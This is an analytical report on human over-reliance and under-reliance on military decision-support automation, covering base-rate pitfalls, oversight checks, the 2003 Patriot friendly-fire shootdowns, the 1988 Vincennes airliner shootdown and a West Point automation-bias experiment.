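# Checks on the misuse and misunderstanding of AI in defence

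## What misuse through misunderstanding is, and what a check must do

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for vehicles, rank possible targets, plan supply routes and draft staff papers. Much of this software is decision support, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran largely on hand-built decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data, which makes them more capable but also makes it harder for a user to see why they produced a particular output.

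An analyst in an operations centre might see a vehicle beside a warehouse on screen, marked by software as a rocket launcher. The analyst knows that the software is "95% accurate", has one minute to accept or reject the mark, and has forty more waiting. Nothing happens until the analyst approves, an arrangement that militaries call a human in the loop. (With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.) The analyst is meant to be the safeguard, but a minute allows only a look at the picture and perhaps at a map. In the AI Now Institute's *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research organisation's chief AI scientist, says that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody can sift through them to find out whether its output is wrong. The analyst may also take "95% accurate" to mean that there is a 95% chance that this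 vehicle is a launcher, which can be badly mistaken.

### Wrong use without bad intent

Misuse through misunderstanding occurs when someone means to use a system properly but misjudges what it can do. Deliberate abuse, such as a commander seeking an unlawful strike and planning to blame the machine, is a different problem, and the remedies are discipline and criminal law. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a commander might deliberately avoid asking about a system's error rate, and more training would probably not help.

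The standard terms come from the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. Since "misuse" in ordinary speech covers all three, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are plainer terms. Over-reliance means trusting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that should have been followed, a tendency called algorithm aversion. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is at the particular task and in the particular conditions.

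*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which people are over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. By that standard, an analyst who occasionally approves a wrong mark is not over-reliant if they would have done worse without the AI. This is a fairer test, but it is harder to apply because usually nobody knows how the analyst would have done alone.

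*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that over-reliance produces. An error of commission is following a wrong direction, as when the analyst approves the launcher and it is actually a crane truck. An error of omission is failing to act because the automation raised no alert, as when the software marks no civilians near the warehouse and the analyst concludes that there are none. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same trap in nuclear safety reviews, where reviewers treat the absence of an alert as evidence, although it may reflect only the limits of detection or gaps in the training data. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it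 ran aground. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because they give a reviewer no item to check.

Under-reliance also does harm. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefit. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a military case, the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop and watch, because correcting by hand makes a crash more likely. A check that taught people to distrust every output would therefore be a bad one. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often arise because designers ignored how rarely the condition they wanted to detect occurs.

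### What "95% accurate" means when targets are rare

Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military and 990 are civilian. The aid classifies 95% of each kind correctly. On average, it flags 9.5 of the military objects and mistakenly flags 49.5 of the civilian ones (5% of 990). So about 16% of its 59 flags are correct, and the rest are on civilian objects.

In general, if $p$ is the share of objects that are military, $s$ the rate at which the aid marks military objects and $c$ the rate at which it leaves civilian ones alone, then

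$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If a reviewer then rejects half of the false flags and none of the real ones, about 25 false flags remain beside the 9.5 real ones, and the share of correct flags rises to about 28%. The reviewer has taken about 25 civilian objects off the list, which is valuable, but nearly three in four of the approved targets are still wrong. To make the list 90% correct, the reviewer would have to reject about 98% of the false flags and still keep every real one.

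In a sector where 500 of the 1,000 objects are military, the same aid, unchanged, flags 475 real targets and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. A tester who used an even mix of military and civilian objects would report 95% in good faith, and a commander who applied that figure to the sparse sector would overestimate the share of correct flags by a factor of six.

### Why a good system makes people less watchful

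After months in the dense sector, where one flag in twenty is false, an analyst has learned, correctly, that checking rarely finds an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites research in which it was more likely with highly reliable systems and appeared in experts as well as novices. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which aids of consistently high accuracy led to more automation-bias errors than aids whose accuracy varied.

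*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people decide where to look by weighing what they expect to gain against the effort of looking. On this view, people watch a reliable machine less closely because that is a sensible use of their attention, not because they are lazy. It stops being sensible if the machine becomes less reliable.

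Reviewers also seem more likely to miss AI errors when those errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, which is the kind of task baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets became rare, people were more inclined to answer that no target was there, although their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. In some experiments the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the pooled figure may be too high. It is a fairly natural inference that the effect carries over to people who review AI output, but searching for a machine's wrong mark is different from searching for a knife in a bag.

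A more accurate aid can be safer even if its reviewer is less alert. Suppose an aid errs in 10% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 2 errors per 100 cases get through. If a better aid errs in 2% of cases and a more relaxed reviewer catches 30% of the errors, 0.02 × 0.7 means 1.4 get through. But if the unit then moves to unfamiliar terrain, where the better aid errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewer stays relaxed, 7 get through.

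### Who can misunderstand, and where a check can sit

Commanders, buyers and ministers can misunderstand the system too, not only the analyst. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) groups commanders' misjudgements under scope, data and the pairing of human and machine. A model that learned to find flooded buildings from pictures of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany. A commander may read that "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" when the data may show only that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. Buyers can mistake a demonstration for a test. The same paper warns that operators will use language-model products presented by vendors as an all-purpose "battle buddy" for tasks that nobody has validated. A minister can also assure parliament that a human in the loop makes the system safe, which Kahn calls a false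 sense of security.

Sometimes the people who use a system are right about it when their organisation is wrong. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues recount, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of them were stealing rather than accept that the software was at fault. Better training for the sub-postmasters would not have corrected the organisation's mistake.

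A check is any person, procedure or technical feature that can stop, correct or expose a wrong use, and it can apply at many points in a system's life.

| Point in the system's life | Who usually holds the check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buying office, minister, supplier | Refuse the deal, or write limits on use into the contract |
| Test and evaluation | Testers, then ordinary users in realistic conditions | Measure error rates and hold back a system that falls short |
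| Weapon review | Government lawyers | Find that a new weapon could not be used lawfully |
| Training | Instructors, unit commanders | Keep an unqualified person away from the system |
| Interface | Designers | Show uncertainty, and make rejecting as easy as approving |
| Approval of each use | Analyst, commander, legal adviser | Stop one strike |
| Monitoring | Safety officer, data specialists | Notice a falling hit rate and suspend the system |
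| Investigation | Military investigators, prosecutors | Establish what went wrong after harm |
| Audit | Inspectors outside the chain of command | Expose checks that exist only on paper |

Early checks can keep a bad system out of use altogether, but the people who carry them out cannot see the vehicle beside the warehouse. The analyst can see it but has only a minute. Investigators have months, and come too late to help whoever was in the vehicle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight of civilian AI in a similar way. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can lead to retraining the model or changing the task, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts.

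The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong labels less often when a correction took extra effort. An interface that requires one click to approve an output but a written reason to reject it therefore discourages reviewers from rejecting errors. Kahn points out that militaries have an advantage over most users of AI because they control who uses a system and how. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 over its Autosteer function, drivers got a software update with no training or certification, whereas an army can require its users to pass an examination. Probasco and colleagues propose such examinations, along with repeated certification of whole units, an AI safety officer in each unit and a record of incidents.

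### Two checks or one

Adding checks helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the analyst misses 10% of errors, and a legal adviser who looks afterwards also misses 10%. If either of them alone can stop the strike, an error gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1%. But if both look the building up in the same database, and the database lists a clinic as a barracks, both will make the same mistake. The pair can then miss as much as 10%, no better than one of them alone. Between those two results, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of one half gives 5.5%. An independent check is therefore one that does not rely on the same data, software or superior as the thing it checks. Any review of a wrong strike, including the one on a school in Minab, Iran,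 should ask whether the people who checked the target were independent in this sense.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) defends the use of imperfect AI in laboratories by calculating that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss only 6%. This figure is a projection and assumes that their errors are independent. Radpour grants that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong output, because the errors then coincide. There is evidence that people do defer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Seeing the machine's answer first makes a reviewer a less independent check, which is a reason to have the reviewer judge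 the picture before the mark appears.

Adding people does not necessarily help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements lowered error rates in most conditions. But in one of its studies, where only 10% of the images held a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling raised the miss rate further. This happens because when each reviewer misses most targets, a majority vote misses even more. If each of three reviewers misses 60% of targets, for example, the group misses about 65%.

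### Testing the check, and five questions

An organisation can test a human check by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets also improve the search. Students who looked for a rare letter T found more of the real ones when the researchers planted extra Ts in the task. Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones, so a drill with fake tanks might do little to help an analyst spot ambulances. Hunter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI advice, which they call a reliance drill: the organisation secretly puts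 mistakes into the output and sees who reports them. In settings where a missed mistake could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command, they would run the drill only in a training environment. Live targeting looks like another such setting.

The same five questions apply to every case from 1988 to late 2026:

1. What did the users misunderstand, or what might they misunderstand? "Users" includes the commander, the buyer and the minister.
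2. Which check existed at the time? A rule that came in afterwards does not count.
3. Who held it? Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise by itself, and that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them.
4. Could it stop the use? The holder needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Someone with the responsibility and without the control provides only an illusion of human control.
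5. What shows that it worked? A written rule shows that somebody wrote a rule. Errors caught, strikes called off and results from drills are better evidence.

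## Two air defence systems: Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in 1988

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis does a similar job on US Navy warships. Both scan the sky with radar, follow each object they detect as a numbered "track", and guide missiles to those that count as threats. In 1988 and 2003 their software applied rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. But the crews were in much the same position as the analyst faced with a possible rocket launcher, and they had minutes or less to decide.

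Kahn and colleagues set the modes of the two systems side by side and treat them as comparable:

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Separate settings that query a track, assign an identity or remove clutter |
| Software picks targets and a person fires (human in the loop) | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
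| Software fires unless a person stops it (human on the loop) | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

Both also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code and Mode 4 an encrypted one. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the crew sending the query may lack the right codes.

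John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use that mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the mode, but by his own account it had no effect.

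### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it marked on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

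The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, so a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

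IFF failed on both sides. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If a power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would not have saved the aircraft, but the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor.

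The crew's IFF query was not an independent check, because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. Querying a transponder that was not working again added no information. A view of the wider air picture, which the battery did not have, could have provided an independent check, and the inquiry thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

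The Ministry estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army site, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. The Cove's figure includes the interceptor's flight, so it is compatible with a one-minute decision. Hawley's figure conflicts with the Ministry's unless it covers only the last step. The Ministry's figure is probably the most reliable, because the RAF inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

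The Tornado would probably have been saved if the crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

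### The Navy F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having units put their launchers on standby. This check let Patriot stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

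In Hawley's account, the director meant only to get the launchers ready, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor, which searched for the target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile. It found the F/A-18 instead and killed White.

The director was the right person to take the second look, and could have stopped the shot by leaving the launchers on standby. The check failed because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, that in this mode setting the launchers to "ready" would make them fire. This is a different misunderstanding from overrating the software's accuracy. Knowing the error rate would not have prevented it, but requiring a separate command to fire might have.

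Public accounts of the misidentification differ. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes a battery that mistook the jet for a missile, whereas Hawley blames a false track caused by radar interference. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, citing Central Command's summary, adds that two batteries reported an incoming missile. These reports may not have been independent. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars could produce false "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, interference between the radars created the false track that both batteries reported as a missile.

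An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Army knew beforehand

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. During the 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles,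 a ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

This is the problem of rare targets on an extreme scale. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Yet two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, and per radar observation it was lower still, since the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. A commander who heard only the smaller figure would have had little reason to expect what happened. (Ding puts friendly-fire incidents at 25% of 12 engagements, but counts a case in which Patriot did not fire: its radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile.)

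The automation also did what the Army wanted it to do. Patriot engaged every missile that threatened an area it was defending, and none of those missiles killed anyone or caused damage. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the other probably successful. A crew that doubted every track might have let a missile through.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, nobody held the system back, and the information never reached operator training. After 1991 the Army also reduced the training and experience of its crews. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" where crews needed judgement. Hawley's 2007 study reviews two decades of MANPRINT, the Army's programme for matching equipment to its users, and finds that officials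 often dismissed human performance problems as training issues for someone to fix later, though most were never fixed. Officials assumed that operators would make up for the software's classification errors, but never tested whether they could.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Operators on the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

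The first official account matched what the crew believed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found the plane was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor.

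Later accounts differ on what information Aegis gave the crew. According to Ding's summary of the inquiry, the system supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the plane climbing. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, citing a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* rather than the inquiry. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Kahn and colleagues for the stronger claim that the crew rejected a correct identification, and presents the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

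It is safer to say that the crew had accurate numbers from which they could have worked out that the plane was probably not attacking than to say that they had the answer on the screen and refused to believe it. A correct altitude does not identify a plane, and the examples Kahn and colleagues give of identities that Aegis could assign to a track are friend, unknown and hostile, not airliner.

The Aegis display showed a plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had pressed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument. One explanation for the reports that the plane was descending is that someone mistook the shrinking distance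 to it for its altitude.

Another explanation concerns track numbers. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding treats as possible but not certain, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, then assigned 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received correct data about the wrong plane. On this account, the crew trusted the system but didn't know the number had been reassigned, because nothing alerted them. An alert might have helped them, but being more sceptical of Aegis in general would not have helped much.

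Congress and the Navy's investigators put more weight on psychology. They thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. Later critics blamed information overload and awkward displays instead. The two explanations are compatible, since people are more likely to see what they expect when a display is ambiguous.

### How the two services differed

Kahn and colleagues argue that the two systems, though similar, had opposite tendencies because the Army and the Navy ran them differently. An Army manual from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Army training and Patriot's success in 1991 encouraged crews to go along with the software. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and someone confirmed the wrong track, so having a person present was not enough to correct this tendency. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors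 to identify a track, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Its training material warned that equipment might fail and placed responsibility on the people on watch.

The Navy evidence is weaker than it looks. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that gives no IFF reply, which would be an independent check. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The same inference from a missing reply led to the Tornado being shot down.

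Both services made changes after their accidents. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and the memorandum approving the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

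After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also did not fire at anything else. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule could have let some through if Iraq had launched more of them. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

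The Army also tried to copy the Navy by giving the Patriot battalion a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. It no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement. In 2006 it tested the centre together with new software meant to fix the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose team observed the preparation and the test, reports that the crews had not met their training objectives and that shootdowns of friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. Even so, the request to release the software mostly disregarded these findings.

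By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching operators how to question its classifications. But it had not made training substantially longer, and the same kinds of error still occurred in tests that departed from the script. The current US directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements for operator training and interfaces.

### Does organisation explain the difference?

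The comparison Kahn and colleagues published in November 2024 rests on two Patriot shootdowns and one by an Aegis ship. This is the most even split possible for three accidents between two services, so the count can't show which service was safer. It also doesn't account for how often each used its system. The two Patriot shootdowns happened less than two weeks apart in a single campaign. Kahn and colleagues rely less on the count than on the kind of error, arguing that the soldiers trusted the software too much and the sailors misread good data. But one accident cannot establish how the Navy tends to err.

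The following month the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, and the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors who challenge a wrong call. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew was under strain from a Houthi drone and missile attack that came earlier than they expected. These findings suggest that organisation matters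 a good deal, but not that the Navy's preference for human decisions protects it from such errors.

The technology also differed. Aegis crews could switch on automatic functions separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Patriot crews also had to be ready for ballistic missiles that leave only seconds to respond, while the *Vincennes* crew had about four minutes.

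Ding offers a rival explanation: both services bought software in a way that left users out until it was too late to change the design. During the development of Aegis, the Navy reviewed the software requirements and then met the engineers once, for a few hours. The General Accounting Office, Congress's watchdog, found that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when, from where and in what form a threat would come. Its interviews took place before the *Vincennes* fired, so they were not influenced by hindsight. The official inquiry into the shootdown ran to 153 pages, with more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA. This is good evidence that design contributed, but not that it mattered most, because by Ding's own account most US military software was developed this way, presumably including many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

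The best evidence for the role of organisation comes from a change within the Army. In 1984 the Army instructed units to leave Patriot's automatic mode off. By 2002 automatic engagement was the default, despite a warning from Hawley and evidence of the risk from the Army's own tests. The comparison is imperfect because Patriot's main targets had also changed, from aircraft to ballistic missiles. To separate the effect of training from the effects of equipment and mission, researchers would have to give people with different training the same task and the same machine advice, roughly as the experiment with West Point cadets does.

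## Experiments on over-reliance among West Point cadets and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. Fairly junior military personnel do this job. In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point gave the task to 236 cadets, who are training to be Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with similar members of the public.

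### The aircraft task

Participants learned to sort aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In each round they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features partly or wholly hidden, and then gave a first answer.

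The participant then received a message from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some messages added that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. The participant could then keep or change the first answer. In about one in nine rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

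The researchers wrote the messages themselves instead of using an actual AI. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time, regardless of how the message described its source. Because the advice was scripted, the results do not go out of date as AI models improve. But no army would knowingly field an aid that was wrong half the time, and people may treat a usually reliable one differently.

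Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the analyst looking at a possible rocket launcher sees the software's mark from the start. The experiment may therefore understate over-reliance in an operations centre, because deciding first gives people some protection against it.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They thought people with no knowledge would be wary of it and experts would know its limits, but people with a little would know just enough to feel confident. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

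The researchers scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity and experience each made up 40% of the score, and two quiz questions made up the other 20%. Only 25 people answered both questions fully correctly. In their statistical model, people with no AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those at the top of the scale.

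The rise is modest, and the fall is less certain than the 16% suggests. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices. It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little", because the raw rates peak near the average score, about 0.22, but the model's peak is at about 0.42.

A participant who accepted a correction to a wrong answer used the adviser well, so changing an answer is not necessarily over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A single switching rate can't measure that, which is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance on good advice and on bad advice as separate quantities.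 Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence of this kind. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

How often participants changed their answers after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The average participant got 2.65 of the five pictures right, while guessing would give 2.5 on average.

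### The cadets' results

The director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point emailed 529 cadets, and 45% of them completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared the respondents with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, at a rate of 0.065 against 0.116. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (0.085) than when it was described as still in testing (0.046). The public's rates were almost identical in the two cases, at 0.117 and 0.114. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advice.

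*What is Human in Judgment?* gives several other rates, which are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| Outcome | Cadets | Public | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not fully defined |
| Changed the answer (descriptive tables) | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
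| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted for personal characteristics | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The paper's main text and descriptive tables give different switching rates, with no explanation. In both groups the lower figure is about half the higher one, so the main text may count only some of the switches, such as those towards wrong advice. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison, since the cadets switched at roughly three-fifths of the public's rate on either count.

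The figures for rejecting right advice are a bigger problem. The researchers say that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. The advice would have been right in roughly 258 of those rounds. If the cadets did as well as in practice, where they scored 77%, their first answer would already have been right in about 200 of these. The researchers count 229 rejections of right advice, but most of these were probably cases in which cadets agreed with the AI and kept their answer.

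The paper concludes from these figures that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms, but the figures can't support that. They also don't show whether the cadets' caution led them to reject good advice. Someone who never changes an answer avoids following wrong advice but also misses every correction.

The result on wrong advice is more reliable, and it probably understates the difference between the cadets and the public. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people who were already right. The cadets were right more often, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them. If practice scores are a fair guide to the timed rounds, the cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public did so about one time in three.

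### Does the difference come from training?

The researchers think West Point's training is a likely explanation, but say they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings. The article also describes the errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the experiment did not include a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

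The cadets had chosen to attend West Point, and the academy had selected them, before any of the training took place, so they were not randomly assigned to it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part in the study, and those who did may have been the more diligent ones. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was 57% female, against 28% of the cadets.

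The most serious rival explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the young public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can see that the tail is friendly has a reason to reject an "enemy" message, but someone who is guessing may sensibly defer to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. Under the stricter definition of over-reliance, which covers only problems that people would have solved better alone, much of the public's deference might not count.

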